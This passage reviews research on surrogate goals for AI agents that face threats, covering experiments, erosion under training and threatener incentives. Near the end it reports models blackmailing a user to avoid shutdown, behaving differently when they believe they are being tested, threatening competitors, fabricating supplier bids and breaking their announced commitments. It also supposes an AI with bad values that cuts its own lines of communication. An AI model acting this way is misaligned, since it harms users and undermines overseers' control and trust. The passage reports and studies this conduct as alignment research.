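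For pointless threats, the researchers checked only whether a method made the model give in more often, since giving in less often would be an improvement. The fine-tuned models had an advantage here because their training included refusing pointless threats. With the other methods, some models initially gave in to some of the pointless threats because they took "burning money" to mean wasting it. The researchers then made clear in the prompts that they meant it literally.

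The capability benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), MATH (mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). To save money, the researchers used only ten questions from each category of MMLU (570 in total) and MATH (350 in total), but they used all 164 HumanEval tasks. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores, though samples of this size can't rule out small losses. The single prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it didn't hurt GPT-4, a model of similar ability.

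The researchers also checked whether a surrogate goal affects a model's honesty or attitudes. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, only the single prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. They also tested whether models agreed with statements typical of 22 personas, such as a narcissist or someone who wants to influence the world, and found little or no change in the answers.

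However, the persona test covers much less than it seems to. The researchers sampled 2,200 statements, but the models refused so many that only 197 got a valid answer from every combination of model and method. Of these, 45 are about deferring to experts and none are about acquiring wealth, which is arguably the most relevant trait for a goal about money. The single prompt also made GPT-4 refuse far more often.

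Because the three-step method has so few side effects, the researchers prefer it overall, even though fine-tuning matched the concession rates slightly better.

### How far the results reach

The researchers did their fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before the paper came out, and the GPT-4 version they used dates from November 2023. Newer models may make fewer mistakes in detection and translation. But a model that reasons better may also more readily infer that a fire harms nobody, which could make the single prompt, and perhaps fine-tuning, less effective. This shouldn't affect the three-step method, as long as the model that makes the decision has no information about the fire.

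That condition is easy to meet when the whole dispute fits into a paragraph or two. But an agent that handled David's correspondence for months would come across the fire threat in emails, phone notes and its own earlier messages, and the three-step method would have to translate all of these consistently. Oesterheld and colleagues leave several complications for later, including decisions with multiple steps, which they expect to be mainly a technical problem.

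They see a more conceptual problem in allowing the models only to give in or not give in, which means the same answer always fits both threats. In a real dispute, Bob's agent could respond to the threat of negative advertisements by preparing a positive campaign, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. Even when there is an equivalent, the response may need to be translated back. If the agent responds to the translated threat by writing to the police about rumours, someone has to turn this into a sensible letter about burning money.

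The experiment also didn't test whether the two concession rates stay matched when the threatener in a given scenario raises the stakes or demands more. The dataset would allow such a test, because its amounts are adjustable. It also has options for changing the threatener's tone or having the threatener argue that the target should care about the burning money. The published results use none of these options.

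No threatener took part, so the experiment couldn't show whether one would have believed in the surrogate goal. The three-step method may make the goal more credible, because Bob could publish the few prompts and the code that make up the disposition. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a similar example of a credible commitment, in which an AI deploys subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. Alice would still need evidence that Bob uses the published code and doesn't overrule it. With a fine-tuned model, she would have to rely on tests of its behaviour or trust whoever trained it.

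The researchers also didn't train any of the models further after giving them the surrogate goal, so the results don't show how long the disposition would last.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer models. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which funded part of the original work, has since turned to other questions. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, its first new evaluations test whether models are willing to make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements later, and it is building a benchmark for how well models understand and reason about them. *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning*, a guide to this work, describes the workflow and which failures should count as unambiguous.

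In its April agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk says current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with substantial context, though it calls its evidence anecdotal. Such weakness is a problem for the single prompt, which works only if the model understands the idea from an explanation. It matters less for the three-step method, where the model only has to recognize a threat to burn banknotes and rewrite a few sentences.

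## Would further training or earlier commitments remove the disposition?

Oesterheld and colleagues tested their models right after giving them the surrogate goal. An agent that worked for Bob for years would probably keep learning, and he might score it on how much each dispute actually cost him, which would teach it to ignore fires.

### How training on real losses undoes the goal

When Alice threatens a fire, Bob loses 60 if the agent gives in and nothing if it refuses, so the agent learns to refuse. Its answers to the advertising threat needn't change, because Bob loses 60 there whatever the agent does.

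| Stage | Alice's threat | Agent gives in | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goal intact | Fire | Half the time | 25.5 | −30 |
| Agent refuses fires, Alice hasn't adapted | Fire | Never | −9 | 0 |
| Alice has adapted | Advertisements | Half the time | 25 | −60 |

Bob's results improve at first, so anyone who judges the training by its scores will think it is going well. The damage comes later, when Alice returns to the advertisements, and by then the cause may not be obvious.

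The agent doesn't have to refuse every fire for this to happen, because Alice has reason to go back as soon as it gives in to fewer than 49.3% of them. If she reacts at once, the fires stop and so does the training on them. This leaves the agent with a disposition that is almost intact but no longer helps Bob. A small correction would win Alice back, if Bob realized what had gone wrong.

### Would a far-sighted agent keep it?

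An agent that cared about later rounds might anticipate this. Suppose Alice makes one threat per round and takes *k* rounds to adapt. The agent multiplies a loss by a *discount factor* δ, between 0 and 1, for every round of delay. If it keeps the disposition, Bob loses 30 every round, which adds up to 30/(1 − δ). If it starts refusing all fires, he loses nothing for *k* rounds and 60 in each later round, which adds up to 60δ^*k*/(1 − δ). Keeping the disposition is better when δ^*k* exceeds ½.

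The slower Alice is to adapt, the more patient the agent has to be. δ has to exceed only 0.5 if she adapts after one round (*k* = 1), but about 0.93 for *k* = 10 and about 0.993 for *k* = 100.

But a patient agent could instead lower its concession rate to just above 49.3%, which would keep Alice using the fire threat and cut Bob's average loss from 30 to about 29.6. It could also refuse both kinds of threat. Suppose Alice burns money for *k* rounds, runs advertisements for another *k*, and then gives up, having won nothing. Bob loses 60 a round only while she runs the advertisements, and his discounted loss is never more than half what it would be with the surrogate goal.

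If Alice never gives up, the original comparison still holds. So a far-sighted agent trained on Bob's real losses would keep the surrogate goal only against a threatener that would never give up. Otherwise it would drift towards refusing all threats.

### What learning converges to

The calculation above assumes that Alice notices individual refusals. She might instead respond to the agent's policy as a whole, for instance because she has seen its code or test results. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learning in such settings. One example is a driverless car that other drivers cut off because they know cars of its type drive timidly.

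Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action in each situation and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the learner takes is the best available, given that it follows this policy.

A ratifiable policy can be a bad one. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller prize alone. In Bell and colleagues' version, the large prize is worth 10, the small one is worth 5, and the box is full with the same probability that the policy takes only the box. Always taking only the box earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. But the chance that the box is full is fixed for any given policy, so taking both is always worth 5 more than taking only the box, and the learner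 can settle only on taking both.

Bob's agent is in much the same position. Once Alice has threatened a fire, Bob is 60 better off refusing than giving in, whatever policy she expects. A learner of this type therefore can't settle on giving in half the time while Alice keeps threatening fires. A high discount factor doesn't change this, because if Alice responds only to the policy, no single refusal affects what she does next.

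The theorem assumes that the learner tries every action often enough to value it correctly. Without this assumption, only the actions the learner keeps taking have to be equally good, so an agent that always gave in to fires might never discover that refusing is better. Bob's agent sometimes gives in and sometimes refuses, so it would discover this.

It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. Developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of answers directly, and Bell and colleagues leave those methods to future work. These methods probably create similar pressure, since they also reinforce whichever answer scored better. The theorem also describes where learning can end up but not how long that takes, so a short round of training might do little harm.

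Other kinds of learner can avoid the problem. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that keeps a set of hypotheses about its environment and picks the policy whose worst case is best. It takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, but so far it handles only small problems in which the situation never changes. Also, an agent good at finding the best policy for Bob might well settle on refusing all threats.

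### Selection among many agents

The disposition could also erode without anyone training an agent on the wrong score, if principals copied whichever agents seemed to do best. Economists study a similar process using the *indirect evolutionary approach*, in which individuals act on their preferences but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. For targets of threats, the material payoff is what the principal really loses.

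*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) emphasizes that the outcome depends heavily on whether others can see an individual's preferences. Suppose many principals have agents like Bob's, and Alice can tell which agents have the surrogate goal. She threatens to use fires against those agents and advertisements against the rest. The first group loses 30 per threat and the second loses 60, so the surrogate goal spreads.

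Now suppose some agents only pretend to have the surrogate goal, and Alice can't tell which ones. The pretenders refuse every fire threat and lose nothing, so principals copy them. Once pretenders make up more than 1 in 69 agents, the average concession rate falls below 49.3%, and Alice returns to the advertisements. Pretending then gives no further advantage, and all agents lose 60 per threat even though nearly 99% of them still have the surrogate goal.

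According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), models in which preferences serve as commitments assume, sometimes only implicitly, that everyone can see those preferences. This gives Bob a reason to make his agent's disposition easy to verify. But visibility can also cause problems, as Ao and Wu (2026) show in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* with a model based on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

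In one model, some people are selfish and others are willing to cooperate if they expect the other player to do so. Nobody can tell which type the other player is, so if willing cooperators are too rare, everyone defects. People can then adopt an AI that can only cooperate, and the other player can see this choice. Cooperation becomes possible with fewer willing cooperators than before. But selfish players can now spot and exploit anyone who adopts the AI. They earn more and become more common, until nobody adopts it. The population ends up with fewer willing cooperators than it started with.

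This effect is weaker when players' choice of AI is harder to see. If players can refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't adopted the cooperative AI, there is an equilibrium in which selfish players have no advantage, though Ao and Wu find other equilibria in which selfish players still have one.

A target usually can't decline to be threatened, so Bob doesn't have that option. A visible surrogate goal could hurt agents by attracting more threats. If these agents received more than twice as many threats as other agents, principals would stop using them.

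The analogy is loose in other ways too. Ao and Wu's players all come from one population, whereas targets and threateners have different roles. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) uses a separate population for each role, which would suit threats better. Principals can also choose an agent because they understand the surrogate goal, even if the agent's recent results look poor.

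### Ways to protect the disposition

Bob could count the fire as a loss in the agent's score. If burning 9 takes off 60 points, giving in and refusing score the same, and training no longer favours refusal. But it doesn't favour giving in half the time either, so the rate at which the agent gives in can drift. If Bob set the penalty at 59.97, an error of just $30, the softmax learner described earlier, with a temperature of 1, would fall below Alice's threshold. If he set it too high, the agent would give in too often and lose the market more often than it would by default.

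Bob could instead keep mixing in examples like the ones Oesterheld and colleagues used for fine-tuning, which move the concession rate towards a particular value. But he would need new examples whenever the agent's answers to default threats change. Either way, the score no longer measures only what Bob cares about, and the agent may start trying to prevent fires that nobody has threatened.

Bob could avoid all of this by freezing the agent, since no reward can erode the disposition once training stops. But the agent would also stop improving, and he will eventually want a newer model. That model may give in to default threats at a different rate, so he would have to install the surrogate goal and check the match again.

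The rule can also be written in ordinary code around the model, as in the three-step method, so that the model can keep learning while the rule stays fixed. Bob still has to score answers carefully, because the model that answers sees a fire threat rewritten as a threat of advertisements. If he scores a refusal by the harm the fire actually did him, which is none, the model learns that it can safely refuse advertising threats. It would then refuse both kinds of threat equally often, so concession equivalence would still hold, but Alice would get less and less. To prevent this, Bob has to score the answer as if the rewritten threat had been real, or leave such cases out of training.

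Code is probably the most dependable of these options because Bob can check whether anyone has changed it. But he can also easily switch it off, and every fire threat gives him a reason to do so.

### Does a behaviour survive training that never tests it?

Bob might train his agent only on other work that involves no threats. Experiments from 2026 suggest that such training can also remove a behaviour.

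In one set of experiments, researchers took language models that followed an instruction in two situations and trained them further in only one. For example, one model had to answer in the language named in a tag. After further training on questions tagged as English, which it already answered correctly, it also answered questions tagged as Spanish in English. The training had removed a behaviour that it never tested or penalized. This happened in many settings, including some where models trained on their own earlier answers or with reinforcement learning, but it happened most often when they trained on another model's answers.

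It was especially common when the prompt contained a switch that stayed on one setting throughout training, such as an instruction to write formally if a number is above 0.9 and like a child otherwise. Mixing in unrelated examples of following instructions didn't prevent it, even when they made up 90% of the data. Varying the relevant behaviour did help. A model trained with English, French and German tags still obeyed a Spanish one. But small details could reverse the result. A model trained on requests to mention elephants would still mention cats when asked, while one trained on requests to mention plants no longer mentioned animals. The researchers found no general explanation.

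The detection step of the three-step method looks like a switch of this kind. If Bob keeps training the detecting model on ordinary correspondence, which never contains a threat to burn money, the model may learn to always answer that there is no such threat. Including varied surrogate threats in the training data would be a sensible precaution.

Other researchers gave models an odd habit, such as repeating a hostile phrase whenever a certain marker appeared, and then trained them to talk like pirates on text without the marker. When the habit came from fixed instructions in the prompt, this training removed it without reducing mathematical ability. Habits learned through training lasted longer, especially if the researchers had trained all of the model's weights rather than a small add-on. In the more resistant models, pirate training reduced the habit by about 25% on average before it lowered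 mathematics scores by 10%.

That is fairly robust for a habit, but not nearly robust enough for a surrogate goal. If Bob's agent lost a quarter of its concessions to fires, its concession rate would drop from 50% to 37.5%, and Alice would expect about 17 from a fire, compared with 25 from the advertisements. However, none of these experiments involved threats, and they tested behaviours a model was supposed to show every time, so they are a poor guide to how a 50% concession rate would shift.

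A direct test would take few resources. Experimenters could take a model with a surrogate goal, train it on ordinary negotiations and measure again how often it concedes to surrogate threats. They would also need to measure how often it concedes to default threats, because both rates could fall and still match.

### Losing the option in advance

A principal can also lose the chance to adopt a surrogate goal in the first place, which DiGiovanni calls lock-out. In *implementation lock-out*, an AI can no longer make the change. In *incentive lock-out*, it still could, but earlier decisions have removed some party's reason to take part.

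In DiGiovanni's example of implementation lock-out, developers prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval, so that it keeps the values they gave it. If a war between AIs then wipes out humanity, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for when the change is a surrogate goal and the AI can't check in with humans. He thinks this would add very little risk of misalignment.

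That may be optimistic, because the AI itself would have to judge whether both conditions held. An AI with bad values might label some other change a surrogate goal or cut its own lines of communication. Developers could narrow the exception by approving a few specific surrogate goals in advance, such as one about Baumann's platinum spheres.

A ban on an AI changing its own values would also forbid it to drop a surrogate goal it already has. Developers who want both protections could therefore add the goal before imposing the ban. The ban wouldn't prevent training from eroding the goal, because the AI isn't the one making that change.

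Commitments about bargaining can cause lock-out too. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands were incompatible, but might fear that the other would exploit that promise by demanding more. So both keep their demands unconditional, and the demands add up to 120% of the resource.

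Whether this rules out a safe Pareto improvement depends on what the commitment covers. Successors bound only to their demands could still agree to make failed negotiations less destructive, as in renegotiation, but not if they were also bound to a particular punishment. For example, if Alice has irrevocably promised to run advertisements against anyone who refuses her, she can't switch to burning money, however good Bob's surrogate goal is.

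Waiting can also be a mistake. If surrogate goals work only when they come before other bargaining commitments, Bob may lose the chance to use one by settling his agent's demands first. DiGiovanni thinks this is more likely if the other side insists on foreknowledge independence.

He expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but he isn't confident enough to rely on this. He hopes to turn a collection of lock-out scenarios into a short checklist for developers and AIs. He would drop that plan if most of the risk came from something a checklist can't fix, such as a general race to commit first.

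### Do current models make these mistakes?

DiGiovanni's agenda proposes evaluations to find out, some of which test what models do. A model fails these if it recommends a commitment that could rule out a safe Pareto improvement, or if it doesn't suggest such an improvement where one is clearly advisable. Recommending such a commitment counts as a failure even when the user explicitly asked for it, which seems harsh, since the model is following instructions.

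Other evaluations test whether a model understands safe Pareto improvements. They check whether it can tell if a proposal is one when given a definition, whether it rejects one because it is confused about the other side's incentives, and whether it treats a disputed question as settled. They also check whether it looks into such options before a high-stakes commitment, if it has the time and tools. The plan is to start with simple conversations, then move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to subagents, and then to more elaborate simulated environments.

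There is little evidence so far. In its mid-2026 update, the Center on Long-Term Risk says it has posted a brief report on its first lock-out evaluations, but the update includes no failure rates. It adds that very limited capacity is holding the work back. The only other evidence is the agenda's anecdotal report that models reason poorly about the subject.

Grading is difficult because experts haven't settled the theory. A 2026 post listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page argues that common ways of thinking about bargaining are confused, especially the assumption that agents play an equilibrium. Experts might therefore disagree about whether a model that gave the standard textbook analysis was right. This is presumably why the evaluations look for unambiguous failures, which DiGiovanni thinks may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

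He also warns that trying to train these failures away could have large, harmful side effects, even if avoiding lock-out is good in itself. He therefore prefers to target narrow mistakes and leave a model's general bargaining style alone.

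## Would a threatener aim at the surrogate?

A surrogate goal that survives training helps Bob only if Alice threatens it. Whether she does depends on her costs and on what she believes about his agent.

### When the surrogate threat pays

Suppose a threatener's demand is worth *D* to her. Carrying out the default threat costs her *c*, and the target gives in to it with probability *q*. Carrying out the surrogate threat costs her *s*, and the target gives in to that one with probability *r*. If she always follows through, she does better with the surrogate threat when

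*rD* − (1 − *r*)*s* > *qD* − (1 − *q*)*c*.

Rearranging this gives the largest shortfall in the surrogate concession rate that she will put up with:

*q* − *r* < (1 − *q*)(*c* − *s*)/(*D* + *s*).

For Alice, *D* is 60, *c* is 10, *s* is 9 and *q* is ½. The right-hand side is 0.5/69, or about 0.7 percentage points, which gives the threshold of 49.3%. Bob can raise the allowance, up to a limit, by making his agent mind a cheaper fire just as much.

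| Cost of the fire to Alice | Lowest concession rate that keeps her on the fire | Shortfall allowed | Alice's expected result if the rates match | Disputes in which she picks the fire if errors vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0 points | 25 | 50% |
| 9 | 49.3% | 0.7 points | 25.5 | 59% |
| 5 | 46.2% | 3.8 points | 27.5 | 89% |
| 0 | 41.7% | 8.3 points | 30 | over 99% |

Suppose an agent fell 3 points short in every dispute, which is a score of about 0.001 on the measure that Oesterheld and colleagues use. Alice would go back to the advertisements if the fire cost her 9, and would barely stay with the fire if it cost her 5. The last column assumes instead that errors vary between disputes, in a bell curve around zero with a typical size of 3 points, and that Alice knows the agent's rates in each dispute. She then goes back to the advertisements in exactly those disputes where the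 agent is too stubborn about fires. The top row matches the experiment's scenarios, where both threats cost the same and any shortfall makes her switch back.

Because *D* is in the denominator, Alice would tolerate a smaller shortfall when the prize is bigger. If the market were worth 600 to her and the two threats still cost 10 and 9, she would tolerate a shortfall of only 0.08 points.

Bob could also make the agent slightly tougher on default threats, as Oesterheld's team suggests. If it gave in to 47% of advertising threats, the threshold for fires would again be 46.2%, as if the fire cost 5. Alice would expect 25.5 from the fire instead of 27.5, so this option does less to encourage threats. But a threatener who stuck to the advertisements would get 22.9 instead of 25, and Bob could be worse off too. If the advertisements did 200 worth of damage and giving in lost him 60, refusing three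 more threats in every hundred would increase his average loss by 4.2 per threat.

### Threatener-neutrality

Baumann calls a surrogate goal *threatener-friendly* if it makes threats against the agent more attractive, *threatener-hostile* if it makes them less attractive, and *threatener-neutral* if it does neither. He wants surrogate goals to be as close to neutral as possible. A hostile goal may provoke punishment, as explained earlier, while a friendly one helps extortionists gain resources. Because threats destroy value overall, most agents lose when extortion becomes more rewarding. A perfectly neutral goal would leave Alice indifferent, so in practice Bob wants his to be very slightly friendly.

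It is hard to make the surrogate threat as attractive to a threatener as the original, and harder to keep it so. Advances in mining could make Baumann's platinum spheres cheap, or other uses for platinum could make them expensive. Death threats are illegal and threats to make a sphere aren't, so the sphere may appeal to a threatener more than it seems to. Money is an easier surrogate because Bob can adjust the amount, but the other costs to Alice may still differ. Advertisements attacking Bob might bring her a lawsuit or put off her own customers, whereas burning her own banknotes would mostly make her look eccentric. If Bob's agent compares only the sums spent, it underestimates what the advertisements cost her.

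Baumann proposes a "surrogate goal function", which would pick a different surrogate for each set of circumstances so that the two threats stay equally attractive. He doesn't say how to build one, but hopes future AI systems could work out the details.

Other people's goals complicate this. Baumann imagines a woman whose relatives also don't want her to die. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make her sphere puts pressure only on her, while a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, so the threatener may well prefer the death threat. If people whose interests only partly overlap all adopt the same surrogate goal, they may make concessions to stop threats that would never have concerned them. Ideally, people with similar original goals would adopt similar surrogates, but this takes coordination, and an individual might do better with a rarer surrogate that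 attracts fewer threats.

### When only the threatener knows her costs

Bob's problem is harder if he faces several possible threateners. Suppose Carol owns the local newspaper and can run the advertisements for 3. If she demands the same market, she expects 28.5 from threatening the advertisements and 25.5 from threatening a fire that costs 9, so she ignores the surrogate goal. To get her to threaten the fire instead, Bob would have to make his agent mind a fire that costs, say, 2.7 just as much. But Alice can use that cheaper fire too. She would then expect 28.65, compared with 25 from the advertisements, and would profit from threatening Bob if his agent gave in more than 4.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for the advertisements.

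Bob could try to set a separate price for each threatener, but Alice would then have reason to claim that advertisements cost her as little as they cost Carol. The scenarios in the 2026 experiment avoid this problem because the text gives the target an estimate of the threatener's cost.

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this difficulty with a simple game. The target moves first. If it gives in, it loses *R* and the threatener gains *R*. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat, in which case the target loses a larger amount *T*. To make the threat somewhat credible, Baumann assumes that the threatener's payoff from carrying it out is a number θ that only the threatener knows. It can be positive, for instance because she gains a reputation for keeping her word. She carries out the threat if θ is at least zero, and the target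 gives in if *R* is less than *T* times the probability that she will. With a market worth 60 and advertisements that do 200 worth of damage, Bob's agent would give in if it thought the chance of follow-through was above 30%.

With a surrogate goal, the threatener has two private numbers, θ<sub>O</sub> for carrying out the threat against the original goal and θ<sub>S</sub> for the surrogate. Baumann assumes that she fully believes in the surrogate goal, so she threatens it whenever θ<sub>S</sub> is higher. If *p* is the probability that she carries out a threat, the target avoids an average loss of

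*p* × *T* × P(θ<sub>S</sub> > θ<sub>O</sub>).

This leaves the target worse off in bargaining. Baumann uses Nash's bargaining solution. Let *C* be the threatener's loss from following through and α the credibility of her threat, from 0 to 1. Without a deal, the target expects −α*T* and the threatener expects −α*C*, so a payment of *R* gives them gains of α*T* − *R* and α*C* + *R*. The product of these gains is largest when *R* = α(*T* − *C*)/2. Each unit by which the surrogate reduces *C* therefore raises the payment by α/2, and the target's average bargaining loss is α/2 times the average of θ<sub>S</sub> − θ<sub>O</sub>, counting negative differences as zero.

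In Baumann's example, both numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate is cheaper by μ on average. His formulas give these results for a fully credible threat (α = 1):

| μ | All threateners who pick the surrogate | Those with below-average default costs who pick it | Target's average bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 58% | 0.60 |
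| 2 | 92% | 85% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 97% | 1.50 |

The best choice of μ depends on how much harm is at stake. If *p* × *T* is 10, the target does best with μ at about 2.7, which deflects 97% of threateners. If *p* × *T* is 1, the best μ is about 0.2, and barely more than half switch. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that without private information, an infinitesimal concession would be enough.

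The third column, which isn't in Baumann's paper, suggests that his formula is too optimistic. The formula uses the same *p* for every threatener, but in his model only threateners who gain from following through do so. They tend to be the ones who find the default threat unusually easy to carry out, and they are the hardest to deflect to the surrogate.

### What the threatener has to believe

Suppose Alice's costs are known but she isn't sure the surrogate goal is real. The agent gives in to half of her fire threats if the goal is real and refuses them all if it isn't. If a fire costs her 9, she needs to be at least 98.6% sure before she switches to threatening fire. At a cost of 5 she needs to be 92% sure, and even if the fire costs nothing, she needs to be 83% sure. DiGiovanni suggests a larger gap between the two costs when the target's disposition isn't perfectly credible, to compensate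 the threatener for the risk.

Alice has good reason to be suspicious. If Bob only pretends to have given his agent the goal and she believes him, she burns her money, and he keeps the market without suffering harm. Baumann raises this possibility but leaves it aside as a separate strategy.

Alice needs to know not only that the agent has instructions about fires, but also how often it gives in to threats about fires compared with threats about advertisements, and that Bob won't overrule it. Baumann suggests that advanced AI systems might run faithful simulations of each other. If Alice could test a copy of the agent, and already knew its rate for advertisements exactly, she would need about 18,000 trial threats to estimate its rate for fires to within 0.7 percentage points with 95% confidence. For a margin of 3.8 points, she would need about 650.

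The copy might also behave differently in a test. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested than when it said the situation was real. That experiment was about blackmail, but a target that could tell tests from real threats could clearly benefit from responding differently to each.

Alice could instead watch how the agent behaves day to day. Baumann sees a conflict here, because Bob wants Alice to recognise the surrogate goal but doesn't want it to affect ordinary behaviour. People infer what an agent cares about largely from what it does. An agent that often takes trouble to stay alive, for example, evidently cares about survival. A good surrogate goal leaves no such evidence. Oesterheld's team counts it as a success when a model with the surrogate goal treats a performance artist's burning banknotes as it did before it was given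 the goal, but Alice then can't tell that model from one without the goal.

Bob could have the agent spend a little on preventing fires just to be convincing, but he would be paying for something he doesn't want. Baumann prefers AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

### Threateners who misread the surrogate or want the harm

Even if Alice believes in the surrogate goal, she might misjudge how much the agent minds a fire compared with the advertisements. An agent that minds a fire of 9 as much as the advertisements should treat a fire of 2 as a much smaller threat and will probably refuse. Alice may then conclude that it doesn't care about fires at all.

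Alice could also threaten both at once. The advertisements and the fire together would cost her 19, so threatening both is better for her than threatening the fire alone if it raises the concession rate from 50% to more than 56.3%. When the agent refuses, the advertisements still do Bob their full harm. Baumann proposes a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that a threatener who wants a stronger threat can threaten to make a bigger sphere or, here, a bigger fire. Burning 18 should put as much pressure on the agent as both threats combined, and would cost Alice 1 less.

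Unlike the threateners above, business rivals often have a stake in the harm itself. Suppose the advertisements would win Alice customers worth 4 from Bob. Running them would then cost her a net 6, and she would expect 27 from threatening to run them, compared with 25.5 from threatening the fire. Bob would have to bring the cost of the fire below 6 to make it the better threat. If the customers were worth 12, she would gain 2 by running the advertisements and would expect 31 from threatening to run them. Even if the fire cost her nothing, she would expect only 30 from threatening it, so she would switch only if the agent gave in to fires more often than to advertisements (at least 51.7% of the time). She might also run the advertisements without making a demand, and a surrogate goal couldn't deflect that harm because there would be no threat to redirect.

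Baumann's θ covers these cases, since it can be positive for any reason. But his example is reputation, which Alice could build just as well by burning money. Spite and stolen customers, by contrast, raise only θ<sub>O</sub>, so they make her harder to deflect to the surrogate.

### What learned threateners do

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a threatener chooses between a default threat and a surrogate threat. But there is evidence on whether learning agents discover extortion and whether language models carry out their threats.

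Reinforcement learners do discover extortion. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work out its opponent's strategy during a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and adapt to it. They then stopped training this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit the way the first one adapted, pushing it into cooperating on unequal terms. When two such extortionists trained against each other, both became more cooperative. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) had already found that agents trained against simple learners learn strategies close to the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson described in 2012.

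Language models can learn something similar. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), trained models steered other models' learning in several repeated games towards the behaviour that gave the trained models the highest payoff.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, the extortionist's leverage is that it can defect, which directly lowers the other player's payoff. These games offer no harmless substitute, so the results can't show whether a learner would use one. Alice's choice would also be hard to learn by trial and error. Each threat either gains her 60 or loses her about 10, while threatening the fire earns her only 0.5 more on average. She would need roughly 37,000 threats of each kind to tell that difference from chance, or about 1,400 if setting the fire lost her only 5. Even after learning the true averages, the softmax learner described earlier, with a temperature of 1, would pick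 the fire only 62% of the time (92% if she lost only 5). A language model could skip this trial and error by reasoning about the losses, if it took the surrogate goal seriously.

Language models sometimes make threats without being trained in extortion. In Anthropic's 2025 simulations, models from several developers blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, though the company had seen nothing similar in real deployments. Claw Times reports that later Claude models no longer do this in those tests. The follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, covers other failures, such as sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Commercial pressure may still lead models to make threats. *Andon Labs*, a summary of tests in simulated vending-machine markets, describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that made a competitor dependent on it for stock, then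 threatened to cut off the supply so it could dictate prices.

Models don't always threaten before they do harm. In the coercion trials of *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 54% of transcripts contained a conditional threat, but 65% contained a punishment meant as a demonstration. If Alice ran a week of advertisements to show that she was serious, Bob would suffer some of the harm before his agent refused anything. To prevent this, the surrogate goal would have to lead her to use a fire for the demonstration as well as for the threat.

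*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on follow-through. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced an intended action and then privately chose its actual one. Actions roughly matched announcements 75% of the time for GPT-5.2, 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini.

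The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. De-escalating only meant using less force, so the 27% isn't a concession rate in the sense used here. The models also had eight options for giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and never chose any of them. If targets never concede, neither a default threat nor a surrogate threat is worth making, yet these models kept making threats.

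GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude made 34. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often did less than it had threatened, and its opponents learned to discount its statements. Under a deadline, it followed through far more, and opponents who still expected restraint lost badly. A target would struggle to treat surrogate and default threats from such a model as equally credible, because its past behaviour poorly predicts what it will do next.

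Other studies also find that models' announcements are unreliable. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), a Llama model broke its announced commitments about 10% of the time in one repeated game and 99% in another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 made record profits in a simulated market while fabricating supplier bids.

Bluffing weakens the case for the surrogate threat, because a threatener who often doesn't follow through cares less about what she would lose by doing so. If Alice carried out only half of her threats, and the agent still gave in half the time, she would tolerate a shortfall of only 0.4 points instead of 0.7. If she never carried them out, she would have no reason to prefer the fire, but Bob would also have no reason to fear the advertisements.

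## What experiments would show whether threateners respect the surrogate?

Since at least 2020, researchers have wanted to know which targets threateners would choose, but nobody seems to have described an experiment in detail. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which the Effective Altruism Foundation published that year, considers people who act through powerful AI delegates. A threatener could target the delegate's own objectives, such as its resources, or what the person ultimately cares about. Threats against the person's values could be much worse, so the agenda recommends studying what would lead threateners to choose one target over the other.

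### Earlier proposals

The agenda also contains a small model of a surrogate goal. The threatener gains 5 if the target gives in. If the target doesn't give in, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out a threat against the target's true goal and 1.9 by carrying out one against the surrogate. If the target gives in equally often to both, the surrogate threat is never worse for the threatener and sometimes slightly better. The margin is exactly as thin as Alice's. If the target gives in to half of all threats against its true goal, it must give in to at least 49.3% of surrogate threats for them to be as good for the threatener.

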